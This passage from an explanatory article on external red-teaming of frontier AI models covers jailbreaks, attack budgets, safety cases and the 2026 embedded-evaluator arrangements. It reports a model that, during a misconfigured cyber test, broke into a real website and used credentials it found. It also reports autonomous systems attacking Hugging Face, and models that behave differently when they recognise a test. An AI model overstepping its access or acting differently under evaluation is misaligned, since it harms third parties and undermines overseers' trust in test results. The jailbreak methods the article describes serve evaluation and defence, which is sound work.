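# External adaptive red-teaming of frontier AI models and its records as safety evidence

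## What an external red team is and what its findings can show

In external red-teaming, a company lets outsiders attack its AI model to find failures. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and the most worrying failures are those that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The testers leave a *test record*, which contains the terms of the exercise, the logs, the grading, the failures and the fixes. Developers use these records to argue that a model is safe enough to release, and regulators and courts now want to see them too.

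The vocabulary is easier to learn from a harmless example. Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot has access to the bakery's whole recipe book because the kitchen staff also use the chatbot. A retired confectioner licensed one of the recipes, for a ginger cake, to the bakery on condition that it stay secret. Customers may ask about opening hours and allergens, but they are not allowed to have the recipes.

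A *safeguard* is anything that keeps the recipes secret: training that makes the model refuse, a filter on its answers, monitoring, or a ban on accounts that keep trying. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines *jailbreaking* as submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content. Everyone agrees beforehand on a grading rule that determines whether a customer has succeeded. If the rule requires every ingredient with its quantity, an answer must give them all to count as a *break*, so a hint about treacle isn't enough. A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable attack that works on most or all requests in a harmful domain. At the bakery, it would get the recipes for the scones and the rye loaf as well as the cake.

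OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines the *harness* as the structure around the model during a test, such as prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code. The harness can affect the result. The same chatbot may withstand a person who types into the website for an hour but fail against a program that logs every reply and tries again all night. The *attack budget* is the hours, attempts, money, computing power and access that the attacker may use.

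A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The bakery might argue that its chatbot can go on the public website, with the filter on and a limit of thirty messages a day, because outside testers worked under those conditions for two weeks and did not get a recipe out of it. If the bakery lifts the message limit, the argument no longer applies.

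### How a red team differs from other tests

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red-teaming. Adversaries learn from failed attempts, and a tester who does the same is an *adaptive attacker*. If the first ten questions to the bakery's chatbot fail, this tester studies how they failed and words the eleventh differently.

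A benchmark gives every system the same fixed list of prompts so that readers can compare the scores, and no attacker adapts them during the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) ran prepared attacks on many systems, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. Three of the systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses with the attacks than without them, perhaps because the wording of the attacks made those models more cautious. An adaptive attacker would have noticed that the attacks were backfiring and dropped them, so the result is weak evidence of how the three would fare against one.

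An auditor checks whether the developer's test plan and logs support its conclusion, and may never touch the model. OpenAI arranged something close to this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Its staff had retrained the model to be harmful so they could estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for this work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors therefore spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and the company changed its procedure in response.

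Bug bounties are harder to separate from red teams, because a bounty hunter is often an adaptive attacker. A bounty offers money for findings, usually to many people. A developer who hires a team knows who tried and for how long, but one who runs a bounty has to guess much of this. For example, in the exercise behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against universal jailbreaks, participants received eight target questions and access to the defended model. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. Participants reported their own working time, and the researchers had to estimate how much red-teaming had taken place. They counted only users whose queries the filters refused more than 5% of the time, since others might have joined for different purposes.

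An internal red team does the same work but is employed by the company. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* includes case studies of both kinds. Microsoft had more than 50 of its own specialists test Bing Chat in weekly rounds, while OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. (The Forum is an industry body, and both companies are members.) *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes internal teams as useful early on and wherever trade secrets or legal problems prevent outsiders from taking part. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company lacks and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

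People also use "red-teaming" for work that does not test safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its models through an interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement. The aim was *elicitation*, which means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give. For a similar reason, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran cyber tests on OpenAI models in 2026 with the cyber filters off, according to OpenAI. The bakery could do the same by giving testers a chatbot with no refusals and checking whether the ginger cake turns out well. Such tests are useful because they establish what there is to protect, but they don't show whether the safeguards work.

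### From war games to model testing

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, the Prussian war game with which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins its history. The Prussian army adopted the tabletop game in 1812, using blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon created formal red-team units to challenge its assumptions.

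Computer security specialists practiced red-teaming before it had that name. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes how a US Air Force group attacked Multics, an operating system that the Air Force wanted for handling secret and top secret material on one machine. The group found enough vulnerabilities to rule the system out for open use, but judged it usable in a restricted setting. That conclusion has the form of a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough under stated conditions.

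Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have narrowed red-teaming, which began as a way of questioning a whole plan, to a hunt for flaws in a finished model. In the bakery example, a red team in the narrow sense tries to get the recipe out of the chatbot, while one in the older sense asks why a chatbot for customers has access to the recipe book.

Sinha and colleagues complain instead that AI red teams lack habits that security testers formed long ago, such as written rules of engagement and orderly disclosure. They also note that a small code change often fixes a flaw in ordinary software, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and the defender can only add layers of defense and make attacks harder. So when a test record lists a failure as "fixed", it may mean only that one route of attack is now harder.

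OpenAI has used external red teams on its frontier models since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, and Ahmad and colleagues give the fullest account of the process. Staff first choose testers suited to the open questions about the model. They decide which version to test and supply an interface and instructions. Afterwards they sort the findings and turn some of them into automated tests that they can rerun with little effort. The choice of version involves a trade-off. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be obsolete by release. Testing the finished product covers everything that users encounter, including account enforcement, but users already have access to it by then.

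Ahmad and colleagues name four purposes of external red teaming. Testers discover new risks, such as GPT-4o sometimes imitating the user's own voice without being asked. They stress-test safeguards. For example, they got past DALL-E 2's defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. They also add expert knowledge and give an independent view. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits as well. The work is slow and expensive, it can distress testers, and a newly found attack is itself dangerous information. Because the product keeps changing, a finding describes it only as it was when tested.

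In September 2026 OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

### Who does the work now, and for what purpose

Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now test frontier models. So do non-profits such as METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. The company Irregular specialises in cybersecurity tests. Another company, Gray Swan, runs fixed benchmarks and open competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and 19 competitions, and the competitions supply attacks for the company's tests. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October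 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Microsoft has formed an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

"An outside group tested the model" can therefore mean several things. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions:

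- *Confirmation* checks the developer's own work. Assessors rerun its tests, review its methods, or follow the whole argument from results to conclusion.
- *Robustness* means testing the same safety claim by methods the developer did not use. Adversarial testing, the attack on safeguards, belongs here, and so do open-ended studies of what a model can do.
- *Supplementation* lends the developer skills or staff that it lacks, for instance a virologist who helps to design a test.

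Only adversarial robustness work is red-teaming in the strict sense. An expert who helped write the bakery's test plan did useful work, but a safety case cannot cite that work as proof that the filter holds. The Forum, which represents the developers, says companies may use all three functions "where appropriate" to complement internal testing.

### What a break proves and what a failed attack leaves open

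Suppose one of the bakery's testers gets the full ginger cake recipe out of the chatbot, the log records it, and a colleague repeats it. This shows that the recipe can get out, no matter how many other testers fail. If instead fifty testers spend a day each and nobody gets the recipe, this shows only that these fifty people did not find a way in that time against this version of the chatbot, and somebody with a week might still find one.

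Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that a team of expert attackers can show that vulnerabilities exist but "cannot prove their non-existence". This asymmetry limits what a red team's record can later be used to show.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but does not establish the size of the risk. UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. This showed that the safeguards, as tested, would not stop every expert attacker. It did not show how many other people would have found the same jailbreak, what harm would have followed, or whether the jailbreak still worked after later changes.

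Whether an attack fails depends heavily on who carries it out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a random search through attack methods with an expert-guided one. On the two susceptible models, the guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Where neither search found any, the paper reported the cost of a jailbreak as "more than" a certain sum and added that the true figure might be unboundedly higher. This is an honest way to report a failed attack, since it gives a lower bound without implying an upper limit. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns reviewers against "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", and concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when far more people are trying.

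The asymmetry has limits, because a clean result can also be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a single result can shift a reasonable person's belief, and finds that for common failures a clean result is even stronger evidence than one reproduced failure. Two hundred clean conversations would all but rule out that a chatbot gives away a recipe in one conversation out of five, but would show almost nothing about whether it does so in one out of ten million. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones, which are the harms external red teams are mostly hired to look for. Similarly, an adaptive attacker's failure counts as evidence only to the extent that the attacker would probably have succeeded had there been a weakness to find.

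Results also go out of date. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), in which an AI attacker worked without human experts, found that robustness improved in some cases and worsened in others between versions, and that the changes varied by kind of harm. A developer who uses last spring's clean result as evidence for the safety of this autumn's model is relying on a test of a different model.

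### Why a committee, a regulator and a plaintiff want the same record

Suppose the bakery's testers got the ginger cake recipe on the ninth day, the bakery changed the filter, and five more days of attacks failed. The manager deciding on the launch sees a fault that the team found and repaired, with five days of evidence about the repair. An official supervising the bakery reads the same pages to check whether it did the testing it had told the public about and whether its safety case is sound. As Bengio and colleagues note, regulators as well as developers can base decisions on such cases. If the recipe then turns up online in the spring, the confectioner's lawyer will first use day nine to show that the bakery knew the recipe could get out, and when, and will then ask why it stopped testing after five more days.

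So a detailed record helps the bakery make its decision and may later help somebody sue over that decision. The temptation to keep such records secret is old. Karger and Schell complained that managers whose systems had failed a test were very reluctant to release the details, and argued that secrecy protected nobody from a skilled attacker. Confidentiality agreements do not guarantee secrecy. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI bind outside assessors to secrecy but permit disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the assessor tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceedings.

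## Setting the claim, the attacker and the budget

A company can give a good reason for when it stopped testing only if somebody wrote down, before the first day, how long the testing would last and what result would be good enough for a launch. The UK AI Security Institute similarly recommends that AI developers start by stating what their safeguards must achieve, the first of its five steps for evaluating safeguards. OpenAI has a similar step in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI lists the plausible ways in which a release could cause severe harm and picks safeguards against each. It then chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold the safeguard has to meet.

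Published work on AI red-teaming seldom mentions a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and host agree on goals, scope and rules. Sinha and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on red teams in computer security, and found that none of the AI papers reported this stage. The teams may have agreed on terms without reporting it, but then readers can't tell whether a team chose its goal before or after it saw the results.

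### Three kinds of claim

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI sorts the claims that outside evaluations support into three kinds, each of which needs a different setup.

A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers draw out its strongest credible performance. At the bakery, the claim might be that the chatbot can write a ginger cake recipe good enough to sell if a pastry chef asks the questions. Testers should give the model the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work so the model could keep track of a long task. Testers with a plainer harness would have underrated it, and OpenAI calls such avoidable underrating "a measurement failure".

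A safeguard claim is about whether the defences hold against a particular kind of attacker, so testers should mount the strongest attack that attacker could credibly manage. When the UK institute's red team broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that made the attack stronger. If the team had only typed prompts by hand and failed, the result would have supported a much narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting. But OpenAI warns that testing with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

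A claim that one system does better than another is a comparison claim. It requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both systems, and the harness must be either shared or drawn from a set fixed at the start. METR's task-length estimates are of this kind. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

Using a number from one kind of test to support another kind of claim causes problems. The AI Security Institute caps some of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. The cap understates what models can do, but the institute accepts this to get comparable figures. Those figures are suitable for ranking models, but they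 can't support a safety case's claim that a model is unable to carry out a long attack.

### The harm, the attacker and the version

"Misuse" is too broad for one test. *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared two versions of xAI's Grok in five harm domains. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Only the biology results would therefore support a general claim that Grok 4.5 was "more resistant to misuse".

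Once the domain is settled, someone has to write the forbidden requests that testers will try to get the model to answer. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts in threat modelling write requests meant to cover the representative paths to harm. The red team won't test any path the experts overlook.

The next choice is the attacker. Sinha and colleagues recommend using attacker profiles, as computer security teams do. These describe an attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, and the team updates them as new intelligence comes in. A teenager with a free account and a criminal group with paid staff call for different tests. The example safety case is about novices, and its red team must have at least the access and means that a novice would have. If a stronger team fails, a novice would probably fail too. But if the stronger team succeeds, the result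 doesn't show whether a novice could have done the same, and the developer and the testers will disagree about what it means unless they agreed beforehand how to interpret it.

The claim also needs to specify the exact version tested. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took the UK institute six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem then prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards. The record therefore includes a jailbreak of one configuration but no outside assessment of the final one.

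A claim has to specify the model's configuration as well as its name. OpenAI describes protecting its Astra model in several ways: it trains the model to refuse, filters the whole system, and later detects and disrupts abusive users. It is also stricter with accounts that it considers higher-risk. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents that figure as evidence about the model's trained refusals. A claim about what a customer can get out of Astra would also have to name the filters and the type of account.

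Whether the safeguards should be on during a test depends on the kind of claim being tested. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is strong evidence for a capability claim but, as the institute points out, it does not indicate how the models would perform with safeguards on.

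The last step before setting the budget is to list the tools testers can use. OpenAI asks outside capability testers to run its models through Codex at least once, as a baseline, because users are likely to work that way. For a safeguard test, the list should include whatever the imagined attacker could buy or build, such as a custom harness. Testers negotiate with the developer over how much inside information they get.

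### How the budget changes the result

In the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's playbook, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that one of these networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, and that no model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the task.

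A low token limit distorts the results by cutting off the longest and hardest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. Short tasks still get a full attempt. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

As the token budget grows, each extra token adds less to the success rate. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose 10 million tokens are enough to solve 40% of the tasks and each doubling adds five points. Reaching 50% then takes 40 million tokens, and reaching 60% takes 160 million. Testers usually stop because they run out of money or patience, while the success rate is still rising.

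A rising curve gives only a lower bound. If the success rate was 60% and still climbing when the test ended, the model can do at least that well, but nobody knows how much better it would do with a larger budget. A flat curve is more informative. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. But a curve can also flatten because of a weak harness. Earlier models often levelled off because they lost track of long tasks, a problem that a better harness can ease.

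These experiments measured models doing tasks rather than attacks on safeguards, but there is evidence that budget matters for attacks too. *MT-JailBench* (2026) ran jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, first with a generous budget and then with a tight one. Some methods depended heavily on the budget, so their success rates partly measured how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. A claim such as "the filter stopped 95% of attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the attackers kept trying.

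Irregular has proposed a measure that takes the budget into account, *cost per success*:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If each attempt costs $10 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $500 on average, which is within reach of almost any criminal. OpenAI recommends reporting the cost because a low success rate may still matter when an attacker can afford to keep trying.

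The cost per success depends on the spending limit the tester sets for each attempt. If ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, that success costs $50. If ten attempts at $10 each produce four, the cost per success falls to $25. If ten attempts at $40 each produce five, it rises to $80, because most of the extra money went into attempts that had already gone wrong. The institute and Irregular found this fall and rise in their own data. They suggest looking for the limit that gives the lowest cost per success, since a badly chosen limit would make the attack look more expensive than it is.

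*AI Security Leaderboard* applies the same idea to safeguards. It used 1,000 randomly assembled attacks per model to estimate the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It left out attacks that change in response to the target, so an adaptive attacker might pay less.

The right budget depends on the claim. For a capability claim, testers should continue until more effort stops improving the results or the money runs out, and report which happened. For a safeguard claim, the budget should come from the attacker profile, because the claim is about attacks within that attacker's means.

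### Deciding what counts as a break

*AI Security Leaderboard* calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains. That threshold is a matter of judgement, and a lower one could have counted more of the same attacks as universal, or a higher one fewer. It matters that the threshold was chosen before the results were known, because a developer who has just seen an attack succeed on 78% of requests has an obvious reason to prefer a threshold of 80%.

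The grading rule must also cover what a successful answer contains. Sinha and colleagues report a complaint that jailbreak researchers often ignore whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. If the ginger cake recipe is already in a library book, getting it out of the chatbot proves that the filter can be bypassed but does the confectioner little new harm. The rule can therefore count only answers that would help an attacker who already has a search engine.

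Capability thresholds need the same care, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity shows how hard they are to word. As OpenAI explains its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model having reached this level.

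Because the threshold existed before the model did, OpenAI could not quietly raise it to fit the result. But "many" has no number attached, and people can argue about "hardened". Zero Energy had stronger security than the institute's earlier network, so one reader could count it as a hardened target, while another could object that nobody was defending it. Listing the features of a hardened target before the test would have left less to argue about. An inconclusive result also leads to opposite decisions depending on whether a company has decided in advance to treat a model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out, or as safe until tests confirm the danger.

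### Failures outside the model

A test can have a sound claim, attacker and budget and still miss the route a real attacker would take. Suppose the bakery's chatbot survives two weeks of expert attack. After the launch, somebody phones the shop, says he is the new night baker, and gets a shop assistant to read him the ginger cake recipe from the staff screen. The recipe has leaked, even though the claim about the chatbot was true.

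Sinha and colleagues make this objection from the attacker's point of view. Attackers exploit the weakest link, whether that is the AI model or the ordinary software around it. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. So testing the model alone may miss a serious weakness or turn up one that the rest of the system would have contained.

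Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the whole life of a system, from the first idea to its retirement, as well as the model. At the start, a red team would ask whether the job needs AI and make the people in charge say what the system must never be allowed to do. During operation, it would look at problems such as alarm systems that give so many false alerts that staff stop reading them.

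Others think AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own kind of testing, and that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues describe this view and reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software. Majumdar and colleagues are less sure, and concede that security practices may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

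An attacker can get around a model's filter through the developer's staff, accounts or software, so testing the filter alone doesn't measure the full risk to the public. A developer whose safety case relies on the filter still needs to test it, because a breach by another route doesn't show whether the filter works. The staff, accounts and software need their own tests. The claim should specify what it covers, so that nobody mistakes a result about the filter for a result about the company.

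### Turning "the model resists misuse" into a testable claim

Suppose a developer writes in the draft safety case for a new model that "the model resists misuse". No test could refute this claim. If testers get one harmful answer, the developer can say that the model resisted the other thousand times or, if they get a hundred, that the testers were unusually good.

The developer first narrows the harm to attacks on company networks and writes: "The model does not help people attack company networks." Now the sentence is too strong. A single bad answer would refute it, and no amount of testing could establish it. The developer needs to say who is attacking, with what, and for how long. Its next version reads:

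> Ten professional security testers, working separately for 40 hours each, will not find a universal jailbreak for network-attack requests in the March 3 version of the model, with every filter and account ban running as it will at launch.

The terms go on a page underneath:

- *Means.* Each tester gets three ordinary customer accounts and $2,000 of usage, and may use any tool that a customer could buy or build.
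- *Requests.* Outside experts write 20 requests, and the staff who tune the filters don't see them.
- *Break.* An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of an answer from the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if it gets such answers to at least 16 of the 20 requests.
- *Second threshold.* No tester may get answers to more than five requests by any mixture of methods.
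- *Check on the testers.* Each tester first spends a day on an older model with a known weakness. If fewer than half of them break it, the exercise doesn't count as evidence that the new model is safe.

The 40-hour limit is also a choice. The UK institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5, so a five-hour limit would have looked chosen to favor the developer. Ten people with a week each are no substitute for one person with ten weeks, who can learn from early mistakes and build on partial successes. A developer worried about such a patient attacker should write a separate claim and pay for a longer test.

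The results can now go against the developer. If one tester has a single attack that works on 17 requests by hour 31, the claim is false, even if the other nine testers failed. If the best attack works on 15, the main claim holds but the second threshold doesn't, and nobody can reargue whether 15 is close enough to 16. If all ten fail, the developer may say that the March 3 version held out against professionals with a week each, but it may not extend that claim to a government agency with a year to work, or to a version whose filters changed on March 10.

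## Securing access and independence for outside testers

The ten testers in that example have accounts, a budget and a week each only because the developer agreed to provide them. The developer could also have chosen the testers, read their prompts as they typed, and kept the right to edit their report. Anyone who relies on the test record needs to know these terms because they affect whether the testers had a fair chance to succeed.

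Suppose the owner of the bakery invites a food journalist to attack the chatbot. He pays her, reads every message she sends it, and can cut any line of her article before publication. She fails to get the ginger cake recipe and says so in print. Even if she is honest, the confectioner has little reason to feel reassured. The owner and the journalist should also agree on terms before she starts, because once she has found something, he knows which terms would suit him.

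### The promises of September 2026

Terms like these became a matter of public dispute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's level of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on September 12 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He called it "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). His pledge followed the news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Outsiders who work inside a company with this kind of access are now called embedded evaluators or embedded assessors.

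Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what such an arrangement should include. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, none of which they own, govern or have other significant business with. Evaluators should be free to publish their findings and to speak unfiltered to the company's board. Unflattering conclusions should not lead to a lawsuit from the company or a loss of funding. The letter also asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's own "highly privileged employees", meaning the systems, data, tools and rooms open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, along with private conversations with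 relevant employees. It makes an exception for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up and whether its teams kept to the conditions. It also wants them to test whether its safeguards survive jailbreaks and prevent the models from giving real help with cyber or biological attacks. Assessors would test the safeguards with *grey-box access*, meaning access to some non-public information or controls but not to everything the developer's staff can see. At the bakery, a grey-box tester might read the filter's list of blocked words but not the staff's messages about why they chose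 them.

Grey-box access gives a tester less than an employee has, but it may be enough to test safeguards, because a tester who knows how the filter works can find its weak points sooner than a customer could. Access matters more when the claim is about how the company behaves, because the evidence is then in the company's records and in what its staff know.

### The access OpenAI granted in November

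OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work mostly concerns alignment, which here means whether the models deceive people, cheat on tasks or work against their developer's intentions. This isn't strictly red-teaming, because nobody plays a criminal trying to get past the safeguards. But red teams have to negotiate the same terms, and these assessors have published an unusual amount about theirs.

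The fullest account is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. Transluce may bring some of its own tools. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

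Transluce says plainly that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

The other three have different arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Mowshowitz reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

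Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR the assessors had very narrow scopes and none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Ahmad said the assessors were getting "deep access" that covered some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

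Mowshowitz writes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this and that it chose credible partners for valuable work, but that the result does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling what it agreed to under the White House Accord and doesn't mention the September 12 pledge.

OpenAI also has practical reasons for caution. It has described an outside cyber test in which a misconfigured environment gave its models access to the public internet. The target's made-up name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Such an accident makes it reasonable for a developer to insist that outsiders use the developer's own devices and premises. It is a weaker argument for limiting which colleagues an assessor may talk to, although internal messages do contain trade secrets and private matters.

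By early December, the scope of Apollo's pilot was in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If Meinke is right, a safety case could cite Apollo's work only as evidence about that part of that model's training, not as an assessment of OpenAI's models.

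### Whether testing the final version comes too late

Apollo Research argued in September that external evaluators usually arrive after the most important events are over. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training.

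Apollo gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is too late. First, some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its public release. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal gaps in them. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo adds that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

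Apollo's argument is sound for claims about what happens inside a company. Suppose the kitchen staff have used an unfinished version of the bakery's chatbot since December, and it has been emailing recipes to the flour supplier. A perfect test of the finished chatbot in February would miss the leak. Apollo did have an interest in the argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this. Outside access before the final version was also not entirely new, since OpenAI had given some external groups early checkpoints of GPT-5.

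The argument is weaker for a claim about safeguards against outside attackers. A criminal with a customer account never gets to use the December version, so testers need the February version with the filters that will run at launch. Timing still matters, because testers who receive the final version three days before launch may find a serious failure too late to repair it. The manager must then choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model with a known fault. A developer making both kinds of claim needs outside testers at both stages.

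### Pay, staff and conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the client. It also restricts the work to groups with another source of money, and few can lend staff to a large company for free. The forum's letter doesn't ask evaluators to work unpaid. It rules out payment or reward that depends on what they find. (A prize for each successful break does depend on the findings, but it rewards the unwelcome ones.)

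OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are fair reasons to object to someone, but a developer could use the same power to keep out its most skilful critic. Readers would not know unless the test record listed the people the developer turned down and why.

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing to a common standard for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote the rules they apply to themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* includes a completed copy of the checklist that comes with AEF-1, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

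Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the standard's clauses on independence and found gaps in most of them:

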